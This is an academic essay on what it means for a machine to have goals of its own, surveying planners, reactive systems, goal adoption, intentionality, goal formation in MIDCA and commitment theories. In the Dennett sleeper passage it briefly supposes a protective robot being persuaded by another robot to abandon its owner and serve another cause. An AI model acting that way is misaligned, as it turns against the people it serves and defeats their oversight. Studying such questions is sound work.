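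Unlike the table, the planner can also search for an impossible arrangement, which matters for the missing-object problem. If a user asked for A on B and B on A at once, the planner would go through all 13 arrangements and report failure, and the formula in its memory explains what it was looking for. No table can lead to an arrangement that doesn't exist. A designer could write one that keeps the arm moving forever, but nothing would make those moves a search for that particular arrangement.

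### Why leave the goal out?

Speed is the main reason. A planner may take an unpredictable amount of time, and Kaelbling notes that planning is undecidable in general, so no procedure is guaranteed to settle every planning problem. A Gapps circuit produces an output within a fixed time. A robot about to drive into a wall must react quickly, and the world may have changed by the time a planner finishes.

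Another reason is that the designer can prove things about the circuit. Kaelbling reports a proof that whenever a condition in the compiled program is true, the corresponding action leads to the goal. This is weaker than it sounds, because for a goal of achievement, "leads to" requires only that the action be consistent with the condition's eventually coming true. She would have preferred to require progress, but found no good definition of it that works for every subject. In the 1990 paper's blocks-world example, the goal is to have A on B and B on C before a clock reaches 2. One of the five condition-action pairs in the compiled program lets the arm take A off a finished tower at the start, because there is still time to put it back. The proof also assumes that the programmer's rules are correct.

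Other researchers doubted that explicit plans had much to do with everyday action. Hexmoor and Nute (1992), in *Methods for deciding what to do next and learning*, group their work under *reactive systems*, which choose each action from the current situation without predicting its results. Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each linking perception closely to action, and some layers could interrupt others. Hexmoor and Nute also quote Philip Agre and David Chapman's claim that "Activity arises through interaction, not through control." Agre and Chapman wrote programs that played video games without planning ahead, although their moves looked planned. These programs referred to things by their role in the current task, as in "the cup that I am holding", without needing to identify which cup it was.

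This is persuasive about routine action. People don't usually plan how to walk around a chair, and Kaelbling, citing Agre and Chapman, says that most of what any agent does is routine. She and Rosenschein were less convinced by Brooks's way of building robots, which they thought tends to produce very specific behaviours rather than parts a designer can recombine. A game that rewards quick reactions also can't show how well the approach would do on a problem like the missionaries and cannibals, where the solution includes a step backwards.

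A machine can also work well without access to its own purpose. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes hiding the purpose from the agent deliberately. The agent could use part of its utility function to score possible outcomes but couldn't examine that part, and it would lose points for learning its contents. Garcia argues that the agent would therefore try to do what its designers want, because their corrections would reveal something about the hidden part. The proposal is untested, and Garcia thought that no existing agent understood other minds well enough for a test. Such an agent would still contain a function that guides its choices, whereas the blocks table contains only the moves.

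### What the running machine can't do

A Gapps robot can behave as though it were weighing its goals. Kaelbling describes one with three goals in order of priority: don't crash, get a block into room 3, and don't bother people. Normally the robot pushes the block and keeps quiet. If the block is stuck in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it asks a person to move the block. Once the block is free, the robot goes back to pushing.

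The compiler had already worked out which action goes with which situation, and the robot only checked which conditions were true. An observer would probably say that the robot had decided the block was worth disturbing someone for, but the robot couldn't report that it had given up one goal for the sake of another, because it has no record of either.

In the blocks world, an engineer who reads the lookup table can work out its goal from the three arrangements in which the arm does nothing. The machine has no procedure for doing this, and it can't discover that "A on B" conflicts with "B on A". If it had a lookup table for each goal, the tables would give different moves when no block is on another and the same move when C is on A. To find that no arrangement satisfies both goals, the machine would need a description of each goal. The simple blocks planner doesn't check for such conflicts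 either, but a programmer could add a procedure that checks for them by reading both goal formulas.

The table also can't revise a goal, because no separate part of it represents the goal. A machine with a learning procedure could change the table's entries one by one, and might then produce a different result. But it couldn't first consider "B on A" as an alternative and then decide whether to adopt it.

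Kaelbling's design for a robot that takes orders shows that these limits come in degrees. She gives the robot the permanent goal of following orders. When a command to move arrives, the circuit extracts the destination from it. That destination is a small encoded goal, because changing it changes where the robot goes. The method handles only the few types of command that the programmer foresaw. To go beyond them, Kaelbling and Rosenschein suggest having the machine apply the reduction rules while it runs, which means giving it the goal expressions that the compiler had kept out. Kaelbling's *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* also describes symbolic representations as often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but still the better choice in some cases.

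### Does the table have a goal?

Tugby describes a family of theories, descended from the 1943 essay, that define goal-directedness by two features of behaviour. A system is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent that outcome. The blocks table has both features. It gets A onto B from every arrangement, and if somebody takes A off, the arm puts it back. By this standard, the table is more goal-directed than a program that carries out a finished plan without rechecking the goal, even though the planner that produced the plan had a goal formula and the table has none.

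The standard of flexible behaviour may also count too many systems as having goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Only the woodpecker seems to have a goal, but the pendulum also ends up in the same place from many starting points and after many kinds of push. Anyone who relies on flexible behaviour has to add a condition that excludes the pendulum, and it is not obvious what that condition should be.

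Another possible standard is that a goal has to be a representation the system can use. This easily excludes the pendulum and the table, but includes the planner, because its search uses the formula. It also explains how a system can look for something that doesn't exist. However, it implies that the robot with the block in the corner has no goal, even though most people would find the robot's behaviour much easier to predict by assuming that it has one.

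Neither side can settle the question by appealing to the designer's intention. Tugby points out that, on the behavioural theories, this intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. A system that came about by accident could be goal-directed, and a weapon could be directed at innocent people against its maker's wishes. Mixing up the letters in either the table or a planner's formula makes the arm reliably put B on A, whatever the designer intended.

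If flexible behaviour is enough for having a goal, the table has the goal of getting A onto B, and would have it even if nobody had ever represented it. If having a goal requires a usable representation of it, the goal belongs to the designer, who uses the table as one means of pursuing it.

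## What makes a goal the system's own?

The blocks planner has a usable representation of its goal, but a user typed the goal in, so one could say that the planner merely serves the user's goal. Covrigaru and Lindsay asked what a system needs, besides goals, before people will credit it with a mind of its own. They call this property *autonomy* and develop their account by comparing a dog with a chess computer.

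Many people would say that the dog is intelligent and the computer isn't, even though the computer beats all but a handful of people. The computer has a goal, since it is trying to win, but Covrigaru and Lindsay conclude that it lacks the right kind of goal. They reject the explanation that a programmer fixed the computer's behaviour in advance while nobody fixed the dog's, because on the standard scientific view the dog is also a physical system and just as deterministic.

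### Choosing among given goals

They sort goals in five ways and ask which distinctions matter for autonomy:

| Kinds of goal | Difference | Kind that marks an autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in or acquired | The system has its built-in goals when it starts running and gets acquired goals later | Neither |
| Endogenous or exogenous | The system itself creates an endogenous goal, while an exogenous goal comes from outside, already formulated | Neither |
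| Single or multiple | The system has one goal, or it has several | Multiple |
| Subgoal or top-level | A subgoal depends on the goal it serves, and a top-level goal doesn't | Top-level |
| Achievement or maintenance | Only an achievement goal ever ends | Maintenance |

Built-in goals are exogenous because a designer formulated them. Commands are also exogenous, but the system acquires them later. The subgoals that GPS creates are acquired and endogenous.

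One might expect a system's own goals to be the ones it came up with itself. Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that in a deterministic world nothing truly comes up with a goal in that sense. A system either takes a goal from outside or creates it as a subgoal of one it already has, and both ways its initial structure determines which goals it can come to have. If a system's own goals had to be new in some stronger sense, even a dog would have none. (A program could also draw goals at random from a fixed list. These would be endogenous, but Covrigaru and Lindsay don't think they would make the program autonomous.)

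Covrigaru and Lindsay require an autonomous system to choose between top-level goals. Someone deciding between watching television at home and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even if they already had both goals. A chess program constantly chooses among subgoals, but these all depend on the game, and it can never decide to do something else.

Covrigaru and Lindsay add other signs of autonomy, such as coping with a changing environment and needing no further programming once the system is running. All of these come in degrees, and they concede that autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder". They treat autonomy as part of how a system is described, so their account can't show that a goal is the system's own regardless of who is describing it.

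### A goal typed in one second later

Covrigaru and Lindsay list the difference between built-in and acquired goals as irrelevant in their table, but they also claim that a system needs built-in goals to have any goals of its own. On their view, a system with only knowledge pursues a goal only in reaction to another agent's goal, and the goal belongs to that agent. The two claims are compatible, because built-in goals could be necessary for having goals at all even if they don't distinguish a dog from a chess computer. But a built-in goal comes from outside just as a command does, so the
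 claim needs an explanation of why only the built-in goal should belong to the system.

Suppose a programmer writes the goal on(A, B) into one copy of the blocks planner before it starts. A second copy starts without a goal, and a user types in on(A, B) one second later. The first planner's goal is built-in and the second's is acquired, but both run the same search and return the same plan. The one-second difference doesn't seem to settle whose goal it is.

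The best reply is probably that the second planner also has a built-in goal, to solve whatever problem a user enters. That goal explains why typing a formula has any effect, and no earlier goal in the system explains the built-in one. Kaelbling's robot with the permanent goal of following orders works this way. But the reply shows only that built-in goals come first. The planner's built-in goal also came from outside the system, because the programmer put it there.

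Choosing among top-level goals isn't enough to make them the system's own either. Suppose someone gives the chess computer a battery and wheels, a second goal of keeping the battery charged, and a rule to go to the charger when the charge is below 20% and play chess otherwise. It now has two top-level goals, one of them a maintenance goal, and it selects between them. Few people would say that this made winning at chess the computer's own goal.

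Covrigaru and Lindsay's other example, UNIX, is harder for them to explain. UNIX is an operating system that runs many programs at once, and it acquires a goal whenever a user starts a new process. They assume that most people would not call UNIX autonomous, and infer that acquiring goals isn't enough for autonomy. But UNIX also looks autonomous by the distinctions they consider relevant. It has many mostly independent jobs, it has to keep some memory free for as long as it runs, and its scheduler selects which job gets the processor next. Covrigaru and Lindsay could answer that the jobs are the users' goals and not the system's, but then one would have to know whose goals they are before applying the distinctions.

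A programmer gave the scheduler the rule it chooses by, but people also rely on some rule of choice they didn't select. A system that selected its own rule would need another rule to select it with, and so on, until it reached one it hadn't selected. So the programmer's role is no reason to deny that the scheduler really chooses, unless we deny it of people too. The more promising difference is in what the rule takes into account. The battery rule depends on one number, while the person deciding about the cinema can consider that the film is long, that a friend is already waiting outside, and that they promised to stay in. This difference is a matter of degree, as Covrigaru and Lindsay would expect, but it has little to do with the number of top-level goals.

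Their account may also be about something other than ownership. A person who cares only about chess has a one-track mind too, but the goal of winning is clearly their own.

### Adopting somebody else's goal

In cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's account, a goal can start outside an agent and still become its own. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) separates *executive* autonomy from *motivational* autonomy. A taxi driver who picks the route to a passenger's chosen destination has executive autonomy. Motivational autonomy means having goals of one's own. Either kind is autonomy from someone or something, so the driver can be independent of the passenger and still depend on the traffic.

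A goal can be external to an agent as a function or as a demand. A function is a purpose that no part of the agent represents. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) reserves the word "goal" for an objective that a mind represents and uses to regulate behaviour. Functions include the useful effects for which natural selection preserves a behaviour and the purposes for which people make or use a tool. A sponge has the function of cleaning dishes but contains no goal. In Covrigaru and Lindsay's example of a demand, a mother asks Mark to do the dishes, and clean dishes are her goal but not yet his.

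They become Mark's goal by *goal adoption*, which Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, defines roughly as follows:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

In words, agent x adopts the goal p from agent y if x has the goal p because x believes that y has it, and for as long as x believes this. (The R stands for "relativised".) If Mark's mother says she has changed her mind and will use the dishwasher, he loses the goal, unless he wanted clean dishes anyway because he has friends coming for dinner.

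Mark also needs a motive. Castelfranchi describes four layers of goals, which in this case might be, from the top, that Mark gets his pocket money, that his mother gets what she wants, that the dishes are clean, and that he washes them. The motive at the top can be selfish, so adopting a goal is not the same as being kind. A baker, for example, adopts customers' goal of having bread in order to make a living. The motive can also be concern for the other person, or a goal the two people share and can reach only together.

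This explains how a command can influence an agent without taking it over. To give Mark a goal, his mother has to get him to believe something, perhaps that she will be cross, and the belief has to connect with a goal he already has. Castelfranchi calls this a "double filter" because outside influence has to get past an agent's control over its beliefs and then its control over its goals. Some methods that work on the second filter fail on the first. For example, a threat can get Mark to wash a plate, but it can't get him to believe that the plate is dirty.

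Castelfranchi set out much of this with Rosaria Conte in their 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action*. According to *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post that summarises part of the book, an autonomous agent must be able to generate new goals as means to the goals it already has. It can still depend on other people for almost everything, and they can influence it to adopt a goal that is against its interests. If a salesman talks someone into a bad contract, signing it is still the customer's own goal, even though only the salesman gains.

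Norms work in a similar way. In *Cognitivizing “Norms”*, Castelfranchi (2013) emphasises that they create goals people did not have before, as well as ruling out some of the things people already want to do. For example, hardly anyone would think of filling in a tax return if no norm required it.

On Castelfranchi's account, a commanded goal is the agent's own because of its connection to the agent's other goals, regardless of when it arrived. This is an important improvement on Covrigaru and Lindsay's account. By this standard, the blocks planner hasn't adopted the user's goal, because it has no belief about what the user wants and no motive for helping. The formula goes directly into its memory. Castelfranchi also has a category for goals that someone else writes into the agent, which involve "no real choice" and no adoption.

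But the same difficulty arises for the goals that lead an agent to adopt other goals. Mark adopts the goal of clean dishes because he wants pocket money, which he may want in order to buy sweets. This chain eventually reaches a goal he didn't adopt from anyone or work out as a means. Castelfranchi lists inborn, designed and learned motives as possible origins. If an agent makes a goal its own by accepting it for the sake of goals it already has, it can't make these first goals its own in that way.

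### Motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995) start from a chain like this in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*. They define an agent very broadly as any object with a goal, including a goal that someone merely ascribes to it. A cup becomes an agent when somebody stores coffee in it, and becomes just an object again when nobody needs it. Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that a rock isn't autonomous, because it isn't directed at anything. Luck and d'Inverno agree that it isn't autonomous, but they count it as an agent when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs.

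The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno call these agents autonomous and say they generate goals from *motivations*, desires or preferences that don't derive from anything higher. For example, greed is a motivation that could give an agent the goal of robbing a bank. Greed is a reason for the robbery, but unlike the goal, it doesn't describe a particular state of affairs to bring about.

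Luck and d'Inverno illustrate this with a factory robot that has three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (maintaining power levels) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals to attach tyres, but it may instead generate a goal to recharge when its power is low, or to pause when it is about to overheat. They call the robot autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it.

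The motivations probably don't differ from goals as much as the theory needs. "Maintaining power levels" describes a condition in the world and looks exactly like one of Covrigaru and Lindsay's maintenance goals. Achievement has the same problem, since the concern for tyres surely came from the factory owner. Calling these items motivations ends the chain, but mostly by ruling out the question of where they came from.

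A later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, puts more weight on requests for help. A cup can't refuse to be used, whereas an autonomous agent adopts a goal only if its own motivations favour doing so. If Michael asks Steve to help him write a paper, Steve can refuse. The chapter also describes an exception, in which Steve knocks Mark unconscious and uses him as a hat stand. One can ascribe to Mark the goal of holding hats, but he hasn't adopted it. The case shows that something can serve a purpose without having that purpose, even if it is the kind of thing that has purposes of its own.

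Luck and colleagues treat autonomy in this sense as all or nothing and say that nobody can control it from outside, but they add that designers can guide an agent's behaviour by choosing its motivations. Suppose a designer gives a household robot only one motivation, to please its owner. It would volunteer for every task and never refuse, because every task would be to its motivational advantage. On their definition, it is as autonomous as Steve. Anyone who finds that hard to accept probably thinks the motivation's origin matters.

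### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers have had a similar argument about *intentionality*, the property of being about something. A belief is about what the believer takes to be true, and a goal is about the condition to be achieved. A shopping list is about milk and bread, but only because someone uses the marks to stand for them. Its intentionality is *derived* from that person's, which many philosophers hold is *original*.

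John Searle argued in 1980 that computers have only the derived kind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a rulebook to match incoming Chinese symbols with symbols to send out. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. According to Searle, a computer running a program is in the same position, and its symbols have meaning only for the people who wrote the program or use it.

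The blocks planner shows why this view is attractive. A harbour master with three ships could use the same program to plan a queue, reading on(A, B) as "ship A is behind ship B". The search would run exactly as before, and nothing in the program determines whether its goal is about blocks or ships. A plausible reply is that connecting the program to a camera and an arm would make its goal about blocks. Searle rejected this reply because the man in the room could control a robot by the same rules without knowing he was doing it.

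Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* that simple organisms, like software, just follow rules, in their case the laws of physics, yet creatures with a point of view evolved from them. This is a good reason to doubt that following rules excludes having goals, but it doesn't show what else a rule-following system needs in order to have them.

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske tried to explain what makes a goal the system's own by appealing to learning. Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever by accident and gets food. After enough repetitions, hunger reliably makes it press the lever, because pressing led to food in the past. In a thermostat, a metal strip that bends with the temperature switches on the heating because an engineer who knew what the bending indicated connected the two. In Dretske's view, what the rat's internal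 states are about helps explain what the rat does, whereas what the strip indicates only helps explain why the engineer connected it to the heating.

Dretske's view is nearly the reverse of Covrigaru and Lindsay's. They hold that a system can act for a goal of its own only if it has built-in goals, while Dretske holds that behaviour which a designer or evolution has built in doesn't happen for the individual's own reasons. But learning also has to start from something unlearned. The rat learns to press the lever only because food already works as a reward.

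Castelfranchi would also question the example, because he thinks a conditioned action often involves an expected result but no true goal. A driver who stops automatically at a red light is reacting to the light, and the expectation that accompanies the reaction only strengthens the habit. With a true goal, as in GPS, a mismatch between the goal and the current situation prompts the search for an action. So the rat could have the history Dretske requires and still press the lever without the goal of getting food.

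Relying on history also has an odd consequence for machines. If an engineer copies everything one robot has learned into a new robot, the two will behave the same way from then on, but only the first would be acting for its own reasons, because the second hasn't learned anything itself.

### The robot and the sleeper

In a 1987 essay replying to Searle, Dretske and others, Daniel Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until then. The capsule needs protection and energy for hundreds of years. A fixed installation couldn't move if conditions changed, so the person builds a large robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other people's robots, which may be competing for the same supplies.

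You can't foresee everything the robot will face, so you have to design it to assess its situation and form its own subsidiary goals. Some of its projects may take a century, and some may be mistakes. Another robot may even persuade it to stop protecting you and serve some other cause.

On Searle's view, the robot has only derived intentionality, however clever it becomes, because you built it for your own purposes. Dennett points out that humans came about in much the same way, borrowing the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that organisms are survival machines for their genes. If the robot's goals are really yours because you designed it to keep you alive, then by the same reasoning a person's goals really belong to their genes. Dennett accepts that human intentionality is derived, and concludes that derived intentionality can be as real as any.

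One objection is that genes don't want anything. The person in the capsule had a goal before the robot existed, whereas natural selection represents no goals and so has none to pass on. Dennett agrees that selection represents nothing, but it is unclear why this should help the objection. If the robot would have had its own goals without a designer, then two identical robots could differ in whether they have goals of their own, only because somebody wanted one of them to exist.

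The argument works best against people who argue that machines lack goals of their own because somebody made them for a purpose. It is less effective against Searle's full position. He thought that brains have intentionality because of their biology, much as stomachs can digest because of theirs, so he could say that the robot lacks intentionality because of what it is made of, whoever built it. That objection no longer depends on where the robot's goals came from.

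People get goals from other people as well as from their genes. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, contrast an employee, who arrives with goals and needs incentives to serve the employer's, with an AI system, whose makers can try to give it the goals they want. But they observe that parents, managers and religions also try to give people goals. If a woman's parents raised her to value honesty, that value still seems to be her own, even if they fully succeeded.

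### Four tests of ownership

Much of this disagreement arises because people ask different questions about a goal:

- Where did the goal come from?
- Does the system contain a representation of it?
- Does it control what the system does?
- Can the system weigh it against other things, or refuse it?

Covrigaru and Lindsay consider both origin and weighing. They say that a system without built-in goals only serves someone else, and they require a choice of top-level goals. Luck and d'Inverno also combine two criteria, origin and the power to refuse. They don't require goals to be represented, since a robot's goal can be implicit in its hardware. Castelfranchi requires every goal to be a representation that regulates action, and requires the agent to have a reason for any goal it adopts. Dretske uses a fact about origin to explain how a representation gains control, while Dennett thinks origin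 is irrelevant.

A goal can pass some of these tests and fail others. The 13-row blocks table controls the arm without representing the goal. Botelho and colleagues describe the reverse case, a program that observes its own behaviour and works out a goal that would explain it. In the simpler designs, this goal affects how the program interprets what happens to it but not what it does. Mark, serving as a hat stand, fails every test but the first, and he passes that one only in the sense that one can say whose goal it is.

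The four tests give different results for the planner, the chess program and a soldier whose officer has ordered him to dig a trench:

| Test | Planner given a command | Chess program | Soldier following an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A user, after the program started | A programmer, before the program started | An officer, long after the soldier was born |
| Representation | A formula that the search uses | A test for checkmate and a score for positions | Presumably, since he can say what he has to do |
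| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes, as long as he obeys |
| Weighing or refusing | No | Between moves, but not between chess and anything else | Yes, though refusing may cost him a lot |

Changing the planner's formula changes its plan, which shows that the formula controls the plan. The same test works for the chess program and the soldier. If a programmer reverses the sign of the chess program's score, so that good positions count as bad, the program starts playing to lose. If the officer moves the stakes that mark out the trench, the soldier digs somewhere else.

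The chess program's representation is the least clear entry. Its test for checkmate may be code that the rest of the program can run but can't read, and its score is a number that stands for the prospect of winning without describing it. On the fourth test, the closest chess programs come to giving up the goal is resigning, which some can do when their score falls below a set level. They resign because winning has become unlikely, never because something else has become more important.

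Most people would readily say that the soldier has the goal of digging a trench, but would hesitate about the planner. Origin can't explain the difference, because both got their goals from somebody else while they were already operating. If being built in made a goal the system's own, the chess program would have a better claim than either. Representation and control can't explain the difference either, unless Searle is right that the planner's formula means nothing to the planner. The soldier can weigh the order against his safety, his conscience and his tiredness, while the planner has nothing to weigh the command against.

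This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ability to refuse is what matters. The soldier also differs from the planner in being alive and conscious, and any of these differences could explain people's judgement. Some goals that people can't refuse also seem more their own than any others, such as a father's goal of caring for a child he couldn't bring himself to abandon.

Refusing some commands isn't enough to make the others the system's own goals, either. A programmer could make the planner reject every tenth command, and the other nine still wouldn't be its own. The system has to refuse because of something it is trying to achieve or protect. The programmer could add the goal of never covering block B, and the planner would then refuse "A on B" for that reason, but it would have no way to refuse the added goal. The soldier is in a similar position if he won't dig because the ground is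 mined, since he refuses out of a wish to stay alive that he never chose.

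## How can a system form, revise and drop goals?

The planner that won't cover block B can't change that behavior, because no part of the program can add, change or remove a top-level goal. People routinely change their goals in ordinary work, often because the goal they were given is too vague to pursue.

### Writing the goal test along the way

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gives the example of an architect. A client asks for a house, says how many rooms the family needs and names a budget, which the architect "will multiply by 1.5 or 2" before accepting it. Further conversation fills in some details, but nobody could turn these requirements into a goal test for accepting or rejecting a finished design. Simon calls such a problem *ill structured*. A *well-structured* problem has, among other things, a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution and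 a mechanical way of applying it.

The architect produces the criteria while designing. When starting on a house, the architect considers the slope of the lot, the number of storeys and the type of frame. When working on the heating, the architect recalls that the house must stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. These requirements come from the architect's memory and reference books, and the client may never have thought about the coldest night of the year.

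Simon thought a program could work the same way. One part, resembling GPS, would work on the current small, well-structured problem. Another part would detect features of that problem, retrieve related information from a very large memory, and use it to add constraints, subgoals or new kinds of options. The program would always have a definite problem to work on, but that problem would keep changing.

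An architect who works like this can undo an earlier decision with a later one without noticing, and some relevant requirements never come to mind. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who starts with the façade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Two architects with the same brief can therefore finish with different criteria, and the client might be happy with either house. Both architects followed the brief, but it didn't settle what to build, so each pursued a goal that included a lot the client hadn't specified.

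Simon didn't think this was limited to architecture. He wrote that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that every well-structured problem is an ill-structured one that somebody has formalised. GPS's river puzzle is an example, because a person had to decide what counted as a state before the program could start. Simon concluded that AI needed no new kind of mechanism for ill-structured problems, only a much larger memory and ways of drawing on it. At the time this was a forecast, because he had a diagram of the whole system but working programs for only some of its parts.

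### The reason for the roof

An architect knows why a house needs heating, but Cox found that the classical planning format leaves out this kind of reason for a goal. The format also doesn't record what is wrong with the initial state, and a person has to supply every problem. Cox calls such problems puzzles. He defines a real problem as a situation that threatens to limit an agent's choices, either by putting its goals at risk or by restricting what it can do.

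The goals at risk can include ones the agent doesn't have yet. If the neighbours abandon their cars and let their lawns grow wild, a homeowner with no plans to sell still has a problem, because selling may become harder later.

Cox's alternative format has six parts:

P_c = (s_c, s_e, B_k, H_c, χ, g′)

Here s_c is the state the agent observes, s_e is the state it expected, B_k is its background knowledge, and H_c is a history of its goals, plans and actions so far. The last two parts are χ, an explanation of what makes the situation a problem, and g′, a new goal that would solve it. Cox wants the agent to work out χ and g′ for itself, so the problem it starts with contains only the first four parts. A solution then consists of an explanation, a goal and a plan, whereas a classical planner returns only a plan.

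The new goals come from an *interpretation function*, β, which takes a state and a goal and returns a goal:

β: S × G → G

When β's input goal is empty, β forms a goal from the state alone. Otherwise, it can change the existing goal into a different one. Cox presents β as the counterpart of the planning function, which takes a state, a goal and possibly an old plan, and returns a plan.

His roof example shows what the explanation adds. While an agent is building a house, the missing roof does no harm, because the agent's possessions are safe elsewhere, it isn't raining and the agent doesn't live there yet. If somebody moves the possessions in before the roof is on, the possessions will lose much of their value when it rains. The missing roof, the possessions and the rain explain why the situation is a problem and support the goal of putting the roof on. An agent with this explanation could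 also see that moving the possessions out would help, but a planner whose only input is "D is on A" couldn't, because its goal doesn't include the possessions.

### Two mines

Cox demonstrates the idea with an agent program called MIDCA. In each cycle, MIDCA observes the world, interprets what it finds, checks whether it has reached its goals, chooses which goals to pursue, plans, and takes one action. During interpretation, it detects discrepancies between what it expected and what it observed, explains them, and forms goals in response.

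In the demonstration, MIDCA controls a simulated underwater vehicle that has to make a harbour safe for ships. It starts with three goals: to clear the mines from each of two known areas and to return the vehicle to storage. It makes a seven-step plan. On the way to the first area, its sonar picks up a mine where it expected open water. MIDCA's explanation is that an enemy vessel may have laid the mine. The mine is outside the shipping lane, where it is no danger to the ships, so MIDCA forms the goal of avoiding it and adds two steps to the plan. Between the two areas, it finds another unexpected mine and explains it the same way. This one is inside the lane, so MIDCA forms the goal of clearing it, and then finishes the mission.

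Nobody had typed in either of the new goals, and MIDCA formed different goals about two similar objects because the objects were in different places. The blocks planner can't do this. But Cox describes a single run, with no scores and no comparison with a simpler program. During that run, MIDCA only added goals and never changed or dropped any of the three it started with. Cox doesn't claim to have solved problem recognition, and he reports that it is hard to tell true problems from minor surprises.

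The demonstration also gives little evidence that explaining the mines made a difference. MIDCA matched both mines to a stored pattern about minelaying ships, and the two explanations agreed about how the mines got there. The choice between "avoid" and "clear" depended on whether the mine was in the lane, which a rule with one condition could have checked. The explanation would have mattered more if, for example, it had led the vehicle to look for the minelayer. The reason for clearing the second mine was to let ships pass safely, but Cox doesn't list that among the program's goals. People put that reason into the system in advance, as a way of classifying mines.

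### When to give up

An agent that can form new goals at any time also needs some resistance to changing them. For example, an underwater vehicle sent to clear mines might never clear one if it reconsidered its whole mission at every sonar echo.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, approach this by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, agent x has the persistent goal p when three things are true:

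- CHOOSE(x, LATER p): x has chosen that p, which is not true now, will be true later.
- BEL(x, ¬p): x believes that p is false now.
- BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p)): before x gives up the choice, x comes to believe either that p is true or that p will always be false.

If the blocks planner had the persistent goal of getting A onto B, it could stop only when it believed that A was on B or that A could never get there, for example because A was glued to the table. It couldn't stop just because the task was taking too long or the user had gone home. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* calls such an agent "fanatically committed". Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow a *relativised* commitment, which the agent can also drop if it no longer believes some further condition, such as that the user wants A on B. Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption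 includes the same kind of condition, so Mark can stop washing up when his mother changes her mind.

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) objects that Cohen and Levesque don't analyse the further condition that can give an agent a reason to abandon a goal. Their definition doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, so an agent could make its goal depend on the belief that today is Tuesday.

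The logician Munindar Singh found stranger consequences in 1992, which Creel and colleagues set out. Suppose a robot has the persistent goal that it rain, and is never wrong when it believes it is raining. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps such a goal forever, so the robot will eventually drop it. The robot may do so only after coming to believe either that it is raining or that it will never rain. If the robot never comes to believe that it will never rain, it must at some point believe that it is raining. Since that belief is never wrong, it will rain, even if the robot does nothing to cause it.

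Creel and colleagues respond by assuming that an agent can't put off acting forever. Unless it decides that the goal is hopeless, it must eventually form a plan that it believes will succeed. The result then depends on something the agent does. Singh also objected that, under the original definitions, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because an intention to act is a persistent goal to have done the act, and someone who has just swung an axe already believes they have done it. Creel and colleagues answer that a lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke, so the intended outcomes differ.

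None of this requires the agent to contain the formula. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Creel (2005) explains that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for people who design agents, not as a logic for the agents to reason with. A program could be committed in their sense because its code never removes a goal early. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead proposes storing the conditions as data. Each intention records what it aims at, its priority, when it should stay in force and when it should end. An intention can also lie dormant without the agent giving it up. A program that can read and edit these entries can revise both what it is committed to and how committed it is.

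### How often to reconsider

Cohen and Levesque's definition specifies what would justify dropping a goal, but an agent also needs time to check whether those conditions hold. Checking takes effort that could go into acting, while an agent that never checks may miss a better option or keep pursuing a goal that has become impossible.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this trade-off in 1991. They compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. The agents worked in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes with tiles. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets. Kinny and Georgeff found that commitment can be effective, even though a committed agent sometimes passes up a better option.

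In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and a matching tile earned more points. Agents could also stockpile tiles, and they had a maintenance goal of keeping themselves supplied with fuel. Her agents used *filtering*, ignoring new options that conflicted with their current goals unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override.

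Pollack varied the strength of commitment over 14 levels and the speed of the world over 11. She ran 51 trials for each of the 154 combinations, and each trial lasted long enough for an agent to move 80,000 steps. The more committed agents tended to score higher, though beyond a certain point extra commitment brought no further gain. She then compared the most committed agent with the least committed one at each speed:

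| Speed of the world | Advantage of the most committed agent | Pollack's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | Small, not statistically significant | There is usually time to think about everything, and scores vary a lot |
| Intermediate | Rises to a peak, then falls, and is significant throughout | Thinking costs more as the world speeds up, but so does missing an opportunity |
| Fastest | Small, not statistically significant | Both agents complete very few tasks |

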